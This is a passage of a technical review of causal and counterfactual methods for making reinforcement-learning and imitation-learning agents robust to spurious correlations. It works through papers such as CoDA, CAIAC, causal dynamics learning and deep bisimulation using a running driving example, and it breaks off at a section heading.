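An ordinary simulation would draw a new value of U and so describe a different stretch of road. Its answers would scatter around 11.

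The same steps can change part of the state. Raising the brightness from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the next speed at 13.5, because brightness does not appear in the equation. Without causal knowledge to exclude brightness, a model fitted to the car's records might use it to predict where other vehicles will be, since brightness and traffic always went together. In its simulated busy nights, the traffic would then vanish within a few time steps, and the agent would learn the same shortcut from the simulated data.

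### Replaying records under other actions

The equation for the next state is often unknown. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020) learn it from recorded data. They assume that the next state is S′ = f(S, A, U), where the noise U is independent of the current state S and action A. One neural network, the generator, computes the next state from the state, action and noise. A second, the encoder, estimates all three from the next state. A third network learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from the encoder's, and the generator and encoder train against it until their outputs match.

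To make a new transition, the algorithm takes a recorded one, estimates its noise with the encoder and draws another action at random. It then runs the generator on the recorded state, the new action and the estimated noise. A variant of DQN trains on the recorded and generated transitions together.

Many pairs of a function f and a noise distribution fit the same records, and without further assumptions they can give different counterfactual answers. Lu and colleagues prove that the counterfactual next state is still identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely, if f is strictly monotonic in the noise. The proof uses percentiles. Suppose that U in the braking example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The observed speed of 13.5 is one standard deviation below the average for light braking, at about the 16th percentile. A monotonic function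 preserves the ranking of the noise, so the counterfactual speed must be at the 16th percentile for hard braking, which is again 10.5. Percentiles rank single numbers, so for a state with several components the argument applies directly only if each component has its own noise term.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, using 50 to 250 short recorded trials of random actions. The method earned more reward than seven alternatives at every dataset size, with the largest lead when there were few trials. In a second test, gravity varied across five settings, from Pluto's to Jupiter's. A version that estimated a hidden factor for each setting and trained a separate policy for each group did better than a single general policy in all five.

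Lu and colleagues also applied the method to the hospital records of 15,656 patients with sepsis. The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, but the estimate came from the learned value function rather than from treating patients. They acknowledge that they can't verify the effect without a real-world experiment. The independence assumption is also doubtful for such records. If doctors gave aggressive treatment to patients who looked sicker than their charts suggested, the noise was not independent of the action.

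The CartPole results with fixed gravity show a gain in sample efficiency, meaning that the agent performs well with less data from the test environment, but they do not show robustness to a broken correlation. If the method replays a quiet night with the brakes on, the night stays quiet and the car is slower. The method could help somewhat with policy confounding. In Key2Door, replaying the first move to the right instead of the left puts the agent in cell 3 without the key, a state it would otherwise never see. But the method replays actions only from recorded states, so it cannot continue from there to cell 6, three moves further on.

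### Swapping parts that do not interact

Generating a busy night requires changing the state itself. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, a method that builds such states by splitting recorded transitions into parts and recombining them. CoDA doesn't need a model to predict the next state, because each part includes its recorded outcome.

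Consider two balls on a line, each moving one unit per step, with ball A moving right and ball B moving left. Suppose that the records contain three transitions:

| Transition | Ball A | Ball B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 8 → 7 |
| 2 | 4 → 5 | 9 → 8 |
| 3 | 0 → 1 | 5 → 4 |

In each of them the balls are too far apart to touch during the step, so A would have moved the same way wherever B was, within limits. The algorithm can therefore combine A's movement from transition 1 with B's from transition 2. Three choices for A and three for B give nine combinations, six of them new. In general, n transitions with m independent parts yield up to nᵐ combinations, so a thousand transitions with three parts yield up to a billion. The combinations only reuse recorded movements, so if no record contains a ball at position 6, no combination will contain one either.

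One of the six new combinations is false. It joins A's movement from transition 2 to B's from transition 3, so A moves from 4 to 5 while B moves from 5 to 4, and the balls pass through each other. If they have equal mass and bounce without losing energy, they would instead collide halfway and end the step back at 4 and 5, moving apart. An agent trained on the false transition would learn that collisions do not happen.

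CoDA avoids this with a mask, a function of the state and action that returns a table of which parts influence which at that moment. The whole causal graph of a billiards game connects every ball with every other, since any two may collide at some point. Most of those arrows are inactive at any one step, and the graph that remains is called a local causal model. The algorithm then works as follows:

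1. It computes the masks of two recorded transitions and finds a part that is independent of the rest in both.
2. It copies that part's state, action and next state from one transition into the other.
3. It computes the mask of the new state and discards the result if the part is no longer independent.

The third step rejects the colliding balls. The first step excludes recorded transitions in which a ball was already touching another, because the ball's movement then depended on the other ball.

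The method assumes that someone has already divided the state into objects and that the mask is correct. It also assumes that a part follows the same equations in the situation it is taken from and the one it is moved to. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. Within either room, ground conditions and movement can look independent, but a slide recorded on the ice could not happen in the dry room. The new states also need rewards, which come from a known reward function or a learned one.

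In the driving example, CoDA would create the missing transition by copying the brightness of a quiet night into a busy day and keeping the recorded movements of all the vehicles. Door is harder. Swapping could produce a high handle on a near door while the arm is still far from the door. But it can't supply the steps that earn the reward, because in those steps the arm turns the handle and the parts interact.

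### Tests of CoDA

The experiments measured sample efficiency. In one, an agent learned a version of Pong from a fixed set of records. The three parts were the two paddles and the ball, and the mask was learned. The table gives the average success percentage over ten runs. MBPO adds transitions predicted by a learned model, and the last column uses three CoDA transitions for each real one.

| Recorded transitions | Real data only | With MBPO | With CoDA |
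|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 87.8 |

With CoDA, 50,000 transitions gave about the same performance as 100,000 without it. Adding five CoDA transitions for each real one gave slightly worse results than adding three. Recombination also makes collisions a smaller share of the data, because it multiplies the steps on which nothing interacts.

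In a task with four bouncing objects, CoDA learned faster with the simulator's true mask than with a learned one, and both versions beat the agent without CoDA. Pitis and colleagues took the learned mask from the attention weights of a transformer, a type of neural network, that they had trained to predict the next state. These weights determine how much each input contributes to each output. When they used the same network to generate next states directly, the agent did poorly. Judging whether two objects interact seems to require a less accurate model than predicting where they will go. In two robot tasks, CoDA roughly doubled sample efficiency with a handwritten mask that treated objects more than 10 centimetres apart as independent.

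None of these tests broke a correlation between training and deployment, so they leave open whether the new combinations make an agent robust.

### Letting the parts overlap

CoDA can't separate two parts if the same action affects both. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by adding a learned model. The model predicts each part of the next state from only that part's parents, the variables that directly influence it at that moment. Two parts may share parents. The designer has to supply these parent sets.

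MoCoDA generates states and actions, including ones that never occurred, then uses the model to obtain the next states and trains the agent on the results. The first step lets the designer choose which combinations to emphasise. In the paper's example, an American driver on holiday in Britain has little experience of driving on the left and can generate mostly left-hand situations.

A model divided in this way also needs less data. For |S| states, |A| actions and an error tolerance ε, a standard bound on the number of samples for an undivided model grows as |S|²|A|/ε². With k separate mechanisms that apply everywhere, the bound grows as k²(|S|²|A|)^(1/k)/ε², apart from constants and a logarithmic factor that both bounds share. For example, two objects with 100 possible positions each give 10,000 states, so with four actions the first expression is 400 million/ε² and the second is 80,000/ε².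 The reduction is smaller if the parent sets differ between regions of the state space, because the model then has to learn each region separately. The proof covers finite state spaces, although the method is meant for continuous ones.

The bound requires samples for every configuration of a mechanism's parents, so the model can combine values of parents in new ways across different mechanisms, but not within the same one. If the force needed to open a door depended on its distance and handle height together, records of near doors with low handles and far doors with high handles would not show how much force a near door with a high handle needs.

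MoCoDA divides only the one-step model and trains an ordinary policy on the data it generates, because dividing the policy in the same way would not generally work. Two pool balls may be independent now and collide five steps later, so the value of a position depends on both. Pitis and colleagues report that an offline agent trained this way solved a robot task outside its training distribution, while standard offline algorithms failed on it. Ding and colleagues later used MoCoDA as a baseline on their own tasks.

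### Swapping whatever the agent does not control

Learning the full mask is difficult, especially from records in which things that do not influence each other always changed together. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, simplify the problem by estimating only which objects the agent's action affects. Their method, CAIAC, computes for each object j in state s

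Cʲ(s) = E_a [ D_KL( P(S′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ⱼ | s) ) ]

Here P(S′ⱼ | s, a) is the predicted distribution of the object's next state after action a, P(S′ⱼ | s) is the average of these predictions over actions, and D_KL is the KL divergence between them. If the action makes no difference to the object, the two distributions are the same and the score is zero. If an object's score is below a threshold, CAIAC treats the object as outside the agent's control and replaces its movement with one from another record in which the object was also outside the agent's control.

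CAIAC assumes that the objects are known and that they do not interact significantly except through the robot. It also omits CoDA's final check, because the learned score is unreliable in states unlike the records. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new transitions will therefore be impossible. For two balls that roll freely, CAIAC would produce the false transition described above. The assumption about interactions is reasonable in a kitchen, where a cabinet door rarely touches the kettle.

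Their tests do break correlations. In a simulated kitchen, the demonstrations showed a robot arm opening the microwave only while a cabinet was open, and moving the kettle only while the cabinet was closed. At test time, the cabinet was closed for both tasks. The robot could still move the kettle with every method. It opened the microwave just as reliably with CAIAC, but only about 20 per cent of the time with CoDA, and it failed to open it without added data.

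A larger test used the full set of demonstrations and then placed the other objects in random states about half the time. The table gives success rates over ten training runs.

| Task | CAIAC | CoDA | No added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Slide cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Bottom burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Light switch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
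| Hinge cabinet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gains are large on two tasks and small or absent on the other four. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that for some of these four tasks, the demonstrations contain no arm movements that perform the task from the robot's starting position, and swapping objects can't create them.

CoDA did badly here because its mask was wrong. The transformer's attention weights did not recover the causal graph in this larger state space. A variant that used the weights only to estimate the effect of actions estimated that they influenced almost nothing, not even the robot's own arm, and so produced impossible transitions. Learned masks also failed in a task of pushing two cubes, where they made performance worse than adding no data. CoDA's earlier success on cube pushing relied on the handwritten 10-centimetre rule.

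The cube-pushing task also separates the two kinds of gain, because its training and test conditions matched. CAIAC did about as well as training without added data when all 20,000 recorded trajectories were used, and much better when only a fifth of them were. It improved sample efficiency on this task, but the benefit disappeared once the recorded trajectories covered enough combinations by themselves.

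### Editing a trajectory instead of predicting one

Counterfactuals can also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out how much of a reward was due to the agent's action and how much to luck. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Look Back*. Their method does not address spurious features, but it shows when counterfactual outcomes are easier to compute than ordinary predictions.

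A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the present state and action. A counterfactual world model also receives a recorded transition and predicts how it would have differed under another action. Kim and colleagues compare the first to a program that generates images and the second to one that edits them. In the browser game Chrome Dino, a dinosaur has to avoid cacti and birds that appear at random. To predict what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped, an ordinary world model has to generate the coming obstacles itself, while a counterfactual one can copy them from the recording and change only the dinosaur.

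Kim and colleagues make this precise for training on N pairs of transitions that share the same noise. If Ω is a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one, the expected error of the counterfactual model (in squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between distributions) is at most

(1 + log |Ω|) / N

The bound does not depend on how complicated the noise is, but an ordinary world model also has to learn the noise distribution. With 1,000 candidate models, the theorem guarantees the counterfactual model a smaller worst-case error at the first step of an episode once there are 269 pairs and the visible noise can take at least 269 values. Both models receive the same total number of transitions. The comparison allows any noise distribution but limits the effects of actions to a finite list, so it describes worlds that are complicated mainly in the parts the agent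 does not control.

### REINFORCE Look Back

The training method builds on REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Luck makes these returns noisy. Suppose standing still returns 0 plus luck and jumping returns 2 plus luck. The agent stands still with luck of −10, so it receives −10. If a separate simulation of jumping has luck of 7, it returns 9, and jumping appears to be 19 better. If the simulation keeps the luck at −10, jumping returns −8 and appears to be 2 better, which is the true difference.

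REINFORCE Look Back (RLB) takes one real trajectory and generates m − 1 counterfactual ones from the same state, with newly drawn actions and the recorded noise. For a single step, the estimated gradient is

(1/m) Σⱼ (Gⱼ − bⱼ) zⱼ

where Gⱼ is the return of trajectory j, bⱼ is the average return of the others, and zⱼ is the gradient of the log-probability of its action. The closest existing method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the same formula but gives each trajectory its own luck.

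The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, under these conditions:

- The noise terms are independent of one another and of the policy's parameters.
- The counterfactual trajectories come from the exact counterfactual distribution.
- Each counterfactual trajectory draws its actions with fresh randomness. The baseline bⱼ may then share the luck of trajectory j, but it carries no information about which action the policy drew.

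Any SCM that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities gives the correct gradient on average, although two such models may differ in what they predict would have happened on a particular occasion. With a learned model, the gradient's bias is at most proportional to the average error in the predicted returns.

Holding the luck fixed does not always reduce the variance. Let σ_luck be the standard deviation of the part of the return that no action affects, and let σ_inter measure how much the effect of an action changes with the noise. RLB is guaranteed to have no more variance than RLOO if

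σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter

which for groups of four means that luck must be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. If the noise decides which action is better, sharing it makes matters worse, because the whole group then learns from a single draw.

### Obtaining the counterfactual model, and the results

The most direct way to train a counterfactual world model is with paired data, in which two different actions are taken under the same noise. A simulator can generate such pairs if it can repeat its random draws, but they can't be collected in the real world. The alternative is to train an ordinary diffusion world model on unpaired recordings, then run it backwards from a recorded image to the noise that would have produced it. Running the model forwards from that noise with a different action gives the counterfactual. If the model is exactly invertible and its only error is in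 how often each noise value occurs, the counterfactuals are exact for some SCM that fits the environment. In practice, both the model and the inversion are approximate.

Kim and colleagues first used a simple guessing task with a known best policy. As they increased the random noise in the reward, REINFORCE and RLOO deteriorated quickly, while RLB continued to learn. In a second task, several agents shared one reward, so the luck in each agent's reward came from the others' choices. With ten agents and groups of four, RLB with true counterfactuals would need 31 interactions with the environment for each update. At equal numbers of interactions, a method that learns its baseline in hindsight did better. RLB outperformed that method once a learned counterfactual model replaced the extra interactions.

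The Chrome Dino experiment used the inverted diffusion model. The table gives averages and spreads over 15 training runs.

| Method | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, true simulations | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| RLB, true counterfactuals | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLOO, world model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| RLB, counterfactual world model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

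The spread in RLOO's collision rate is about twice its average, which suggests that a few failed runs account for much of the difference between RLOO and RLB. RLB's advantage may therefore come more from reliable training than from a better typical policy.

None of this would stop the car from using brightness as a shortcut. An unbiased gradient with less variance still leads towards the policy with the highest reward in training, where the brightness policy and the traffic policy earn the same reward. If the car simulates braking on a recorded night with little traffic, the counterfactual night also has little traffic, so brightness and traffic remain correlated. Kim and colleagues also leave aside hidden variables that persist over time, because these violate the assumption that the noise is independent. The daily cycle that affects both brightness and traffic is one such variable.

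### Choosing which counterfactual examples to add

Generating every possible combination may be impractical, especially if a person has to recreate each one on a real robot. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) study how to choose a small number of examples that repair a particular policy. They use behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from camera images, without a reward.

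D'urso and colleagues create counterfactuals by changing the image in a demonstration while keeping the expert's action. A simulator renders the demonstration again with different lighting, a recoloured table, an irrelevant object nearby or a cloth under the cubes. The expert's action remains correct as long as the change does not affect the task. If the policy's action changes anyway, the policy is relying on something it should ignore. Action drift is the average size of the change in the policy's action, after rescaling each component, and can be measured without test runs of the robot. Across the tested conditions, those with higher action drift tended to have higher failure rates, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 on two tasks.

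Choosing the examples with the highest drift can waste the budget on many instances of one weakness. The method therefore records how each component of the action changed and repeatedly adds the example that best covers large changes not yet represented. The policy then trains further on the original demonstrations and the chosen examples, using the expert's original actions for both.

The table gives success rates for handing a cube from one robot arm to another and for stacking two cubes. "Known changes" are the 22 conditions available for selection, and "new changes" use other colours, shadows and objects.

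| Task and selection | Examples added | Original scene | Known changes | New changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, no repair | 0 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Transfer, random | 20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Transfer, highest drift | 20 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Transfer, varied responses | 20 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Transfer, random | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Stacking, no repair | 0 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
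| Stacking, random | 30 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stacking, highest drift | 30 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Stacking, varied responses | 30 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Stacking, random | 500 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

With few examples, careful selection clearly helped on the known changes but helped less on new ones, particularly in stacking, where the success rate in the worst new condition was 0.02. A random set of 500 examples did best on new changes in both tasks. Adding 30 stacking examples from a single category, such as distracting objects, improved performance in that category but left at least one other condition with no successes.

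These averages come from three training runs per method, and D'urso and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They also worked entirely in simulation. The selection step reduces the number of examples to train on or recreate, but it still requires rendering a large pool of altered images to choose from, which for stacking was 2,200 paired episodes.

The method depends on someone knowing which changes do not affect the correct action. For the driving car, an engineer could render busy days as busy nights and keep the expert's slow driving. Changing the traffic while keeping the expert's actions would be wrong, because a car that ignored added vehicles would hit them. In Door, moving the handle changes the correct action, so the original demonstration no longer shows what to do.

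## Learning which variables matter causally

An engineer who knows that brightness is irrelevant to driving can withhold it from the policy, so that the policy can't use it as a shortcut. She then doesn't have to generate examples of nights with heavy traffic. Methods that remove a misleading variable from the policy's inputs or from a model of the environment differ mainly in how the engineer or the algorithm identifies that variable.

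Removing an input works only for distraction correlations, since a composition task such as Door requires both inputs. A causal model of the environment can still help with composition tasks, because it can keep both variables and leave out a false link between them.

### A mask supplied by hand

In their December 2025 survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues test the simplest version, in which a person chooses the inputs. In their task, CartPole, the agent observes four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. They added eight features that signalled the best action during training but were pure noise in the test. Standard PPO received all twelve numbers, while CausalPPO, the same algorithm, received only the original four.

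| Pole | Standard PPO, training | Standard PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The researchers supplied the mask themselves, so the experiment shows how much it helps to know which variables are causal but leaves open how to find them. CausalPPO's equal scores in training and testing also follow from the design, because only the eight added features changed and CausalPPO never received them.

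A correct mask can reduce training reward, as it did with the heavy pole. CausalPPO scored 346 in training, while standard PPO scored 490 because it could use the added features to choose its actions. An engineer who compared the two agents by training reward alone would have chosen standard PPO, which scored 14 in the test.

### Learning a sparse graph of the dynamics

When nobody can supply the mask, an algorithm may be able to infer from data which variables influence which. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. An ordinary, dense neural model of this room predicts each variable from all the others, so its prediction for door A can go wrong when the clock shows a time absent from the training data. The paper's method, causal dynamics learning (CDL), predicts door A only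 from the variables that influence it.

To decide whether variable i influences variable j one step later, CDL makes two predictions of j. One uses the whole state and the action, and the other leaves out i. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the omission costs:

CMI(i → j) = E[ log p(s′ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

CDL draws an arrow from i to j if this number reaches a chosen threshold.

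Suppose that heavy traffic always holds the car up at the next step and light traffic never does. Heavy and light traffic are equally common, and brightness matches traffic in 90 per cent of the records. Leaving out brightness does not worsen the prediction, because traffic already determines the outcome, so the CMI for brightness is 0. Leaving out traffic means predicting from brightness, which is wrong one time in ten, so the CMI for traffic is 0.33. CDL therefore draws an arrow from traffic only. If brightness matched traffic in 99 per cent of the records, the CMI for traffic would fall to 0.06. With a perfect match, both CMIs would be 0 and the test could not distinguish the two variables.

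Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per arrow is enough under these assumptions:

- The agent observes the full state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action.
- Every variable influences its own next value.
- No variable influences another within the same time step, or backwards in time.
- Given the present state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of one another.
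- The statistical dependencies in the data match the arrows in the graph, with no influences that happen to cancel out.

Some common state representations violate these assumptions. If a robot's state includes both its joint angles and its hand position, these variables contain overlapping information within a single time step. The pixels of an image are also rarely independent of one another.

CDL trains one network per predicted variable, because using a separate network to test each pair of variables would make the number of networks grow with the square of the number of variables. Each network turns every input into a list of features and takes the largest value in each position across the inputs, so setting an input's features to minus infinity removes that input. To collect useful data, an exploring agent earns reward in states where the dense prediction is more accurate than the sparse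 one, since such a gap suggests that the causal graph is missing an arrow.

CDL then uses the graph to remove variables from the state. It keeps the variables that the agent's actions can influence, directly or indirectly, and the variables that affect what those actions do. In the driving example, it would keep the car's speed and the traffic, which can block the car, but drop brightness. Another network learns the reward from the remaining variables, and a planner searches for good sequences of actions.

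Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. One contains ten objects whose colours influence each other according to a hidden graph. The other contains a robot arm, three cubes and three markers that move at random. CDL correctly classified at least 99 per cent of the possible arrows as present or absent in the first environment and 90.2 per cent in the second, where it got about 54 of 552 wrong. Another method, which penalises the number of arrows, classified 84.4 per cent correctly in the second environment.

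The researchers then moved the coloured objects or the markers to positions absent from training and measured how well each model predicted the other variables. The dense models had predicted about as well as CDL in familiar states, but their accuracy fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some complex settings. CDL's accuracy changed little, and its policies also did best in unfamiliar states.

These tests gave irrelevant variables new values, which is an easier test than reversing a correlation. The markers started each episode in random places, so the training data contained no strong correlation between them and the cubes. The experiments therefore show that CDL is robust to unfamiliar values of distractors, but they didn't test it on training data in which a distractor almost always accompanied the cause.

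CDL also keeps everything the robot can control, even when the task involves only one object. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns which variables the reward depends on as well, so it can keep a smaller set for each task.

### Relations that hold in several environments

With data from several environments, an algorithm can look for relations that stay the same in all of them. Suppose that traffic t is +1 when heavy and −1 when light, equally often, and that the benefit of driving slowly is y = 2t. In city A, the streets are busy by day, so brightness b equals t. In city B, they are busy at night, so b equals −t. Predicting y from traffic alone gives a coefficient of 2 in both cities. Predicting it from brightness alone gives 2 in city A and −2 in city B, and this change of sign shows that the link between brightness and the benefit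 of driving slowly is spurious.

Combining the records of both cities does not always stop the prediction from relying on brightness. Suppose the car's sensor reports traffic as x = t + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36, and 90 per cent of the records come from city A. The linear prediction with the smallest mean squared error is then x + 0.8b, where b is brightness. The table compares its error with that of the best prediction from x alone.

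| Prediction | City A | City B | Average over the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.8b | 0.40 | 3.60 | 0.72 |
| 1.47x | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Ordinary training yields the prediction that uses brightness, because its average error is lower. A method that requires the same relation in both cities yields 1.47x, which is less accurate in city A but much more accurate in city B.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) applied this idea to reinforcement learning. In a block MDP, a hidden state generates what the agent observes. The environments share hidden states, transitions and rewards but produce different observations, for example because a camera has moved or the lighting has changed. Each observation must still determine the hidden state, a condition the noisy traffic sensor above would violate.

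The method draws on invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It looks for a representation φ and a linear predictor w that solve

min_{φ, w} Σₑ Rₑ(w · φ)  subject to w being the best predictor from φ in every environment e

where Rₑ is the prediction error in environment e. In the example, φ = x satisfies the condition, because the best coefficient is 1.47 in both cities. The pair φ = (x, b) doesn't, because the best predictor is 2b in city A and −2b in city B. The exact problem is generally too hard to solve, so in practice a penalty replaces the condition.

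A reinforcement learning agent needs to track the indirect causes of its reward as well as the direct ones. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities, which determine later positions and angles. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues therefore keep all the ancestors of the reward in the causal graph. They prove that these variables preserve the rewards and transitions in every environment of the family if each environment results from an outside change to a single observed variable.

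They also bound the error in the value of a policy π when an engineer computes it from a learned representation:

|Q^π(x, a) − Q̄^π(φ(x), a)| ≤ (J_R + γ L J_D) / (1 − γ)

J_R and J_D are the largest errors in the predicted rewards and transitions, and L limits how sharply the policy's value can change. With a discount factor of 0.99, the division multiplies the errors by 100. J_R and J_D cover all observations, including those that never occurred in training, so the bound can be large even when the average training error is small.

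Zhang, Lyle and colleagues report better generalization than baselines trained on one or several environments. But the approach needs training environments that differ in the right way. If city B were like city A, both coefficients would be 2 everywhere, so they would not distinguish traffic from brightness. An agent with only the nominal driving environment has the same problem.

### Grouping states by their consequences

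*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduces deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which uses the reward to decide what an agent should ignore in camera images. DBC relies on an older definition of equivalence, under which two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. For a driver, two street scenes that differ only in the shape of the clouds are bisimilar.

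In practice, states are rarely exactly equivalent, so DBC uses a distance. An encoder φ turns each observation into a short list of numbers z, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

for randomly chosen pairs of observations i and j. P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are the predicted distributions of the next codes, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Two codes should therefore be as far apart as their rewards and predicted futures. The algorithm updates the policy, the encoder and the prediction model in turn, with SAC as the underlying learner.

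Suppose the reward per step is 1 on an empty road and 0 in heavy traffic, traffic never changes, and γ = 0.9. Two scenes with the same traffic should have a distance of 0, whatever the light. For two scenes with different traffic, the distance d satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10.

DBC would therefore discard brightness if the data contained busy nights. But if the data contains only busy days (brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8) and quiet nights (0.1, 0.2), the encoder needs only to place these two scenes 10 apart. Both z = 12.5 × brightness and z = 16.7 × traffic do this with zero loss, but the brightness encoder gives a busy night the same code as a quiet one.

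Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with moving distractors and natural videos behind them, and on a highway in Carla with clouds, changing weather and different times of day. They found it substantially more robust to such distractions than methods that learn to reconstruct the image or predict the future. The method's argument applies to a background video unrelated to the task, because the same situation occurs with many backgrounds.

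DBC may not remove even this kind of noise completely. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tests DBC in a two-dimensional maze with five added noise variables and finds that the learned representation retains noise that is correlated over time. The paper attributes this to DBC's loss, which does not guarantee the coarsest valid grouping of states, and to DBC's prediction model, which makes predictable noise worth encoding.

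Another limitation of bisimulation is that its representation depends on the reward. If the reward concerns only door A, the representation may omit door B, which the robot could need for its next task. Wang and colleagues cite this limitation in arguing for CDL over bisimulation. They add that a dense model of the remaining variables can still contain false links between them. For a single known task, however, a representation that omits door B is smaller and may be easier to learn from.

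### Causal confusion in imitation

An imitator faces a related problem, because it has to work out which parts of a scene the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns to copy the driver from camera images can predict braking very accurately from the light. On the road it brakes only once the light is on, and since the light is an effect of braking, it may fail to brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

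As with policy confounding, the correlation breaks without any outside change, as soon as the imitator's own actions replace the expert's. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Both collision figures varied widely.

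Their remedy trains one policy for every possible answer and then finds out which answer is right:

1. A vector G of zeros and ones represents a causal graph. Each entry states whether one state variable influences the expert.
2. A single network learns to copy the expert under randomly drawn graphs. It computes π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where X is the state and the multiplication ⊙ sets the excluded variables to zero.
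3. The algorithm gathers evidence about the graphs. It either runs the policies in the environment and records their returns, or asks the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most.
4. A linear regression gives each variable a weight, and the algorithm tries graphs with high total weight more often. It finally returns the graph with the highest total.

With 30 variables there are over a billion possible graphs, but the regression has only 30 weights and a constant. Suppose there are two variables, the pedestrian and the light. A policy using only the pedestrian earns a return of 1, one using both earns 0.2, and those using only the light or neither variable earn 0. Policies that include the pedestrian average 0.6 and those that exclude it average 0, so its weight is 0.6. Policies that include the light average 0.1 and those that exclude it average 0.5, so its weight is −0.4.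 The algorithm therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

### Tests of the graph-conditioned policy

De Haan and colleagues created the problem on purpose by adding the expert's previous action to the state in MountainCar, the Hopper robot and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Ordinary imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations or failed completely, although they predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly.

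Running the policies fixed most of the problem on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and the algorithm found the correct graph for both. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which matches the imitator's trajectories to the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries also helped on both tasks. DAgger, the usual way to query an expert about states the imitator visits, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

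In the Atari games, running the policies restored the reward in Pong and UpNDown to the level of an imitator trained without the symbol, and improved it in Enduro. Expert queries did not work in these games, and de Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

Returns can reveal a policy's mistaken reliance on the brake light because the light's link with braking breaks when the imitator drives. They would not reveal reliance on brightness in the nominal driving environment, where the policy that uses brightness earns full reward. An expert could show whether brightness matters if shown a busy night, but the algorithm selects its queries only from states that the policies have visited.

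*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects to the large number of graphs, the need to act in the environment during training, and the use of test tasks in which the researchers had inserted the misleading variable. It treats only the case where the misleading information is the previous action. Because this is known in advance, its method can be simpler and learn entirely from recorded demonstrations.

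*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gets its evidence by varying the state in which the system starts, so it needs no expert queries, reward function or causal graph. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its mask never removes a variable that influences the expert, though it may keep some that don't. It demonstrates the method on CartPole and on Reacher, a simulated arm. In the driving example, such an intervention would help if the engineer could start the demonstrations on busy nights.

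### When learned variables mix the causes

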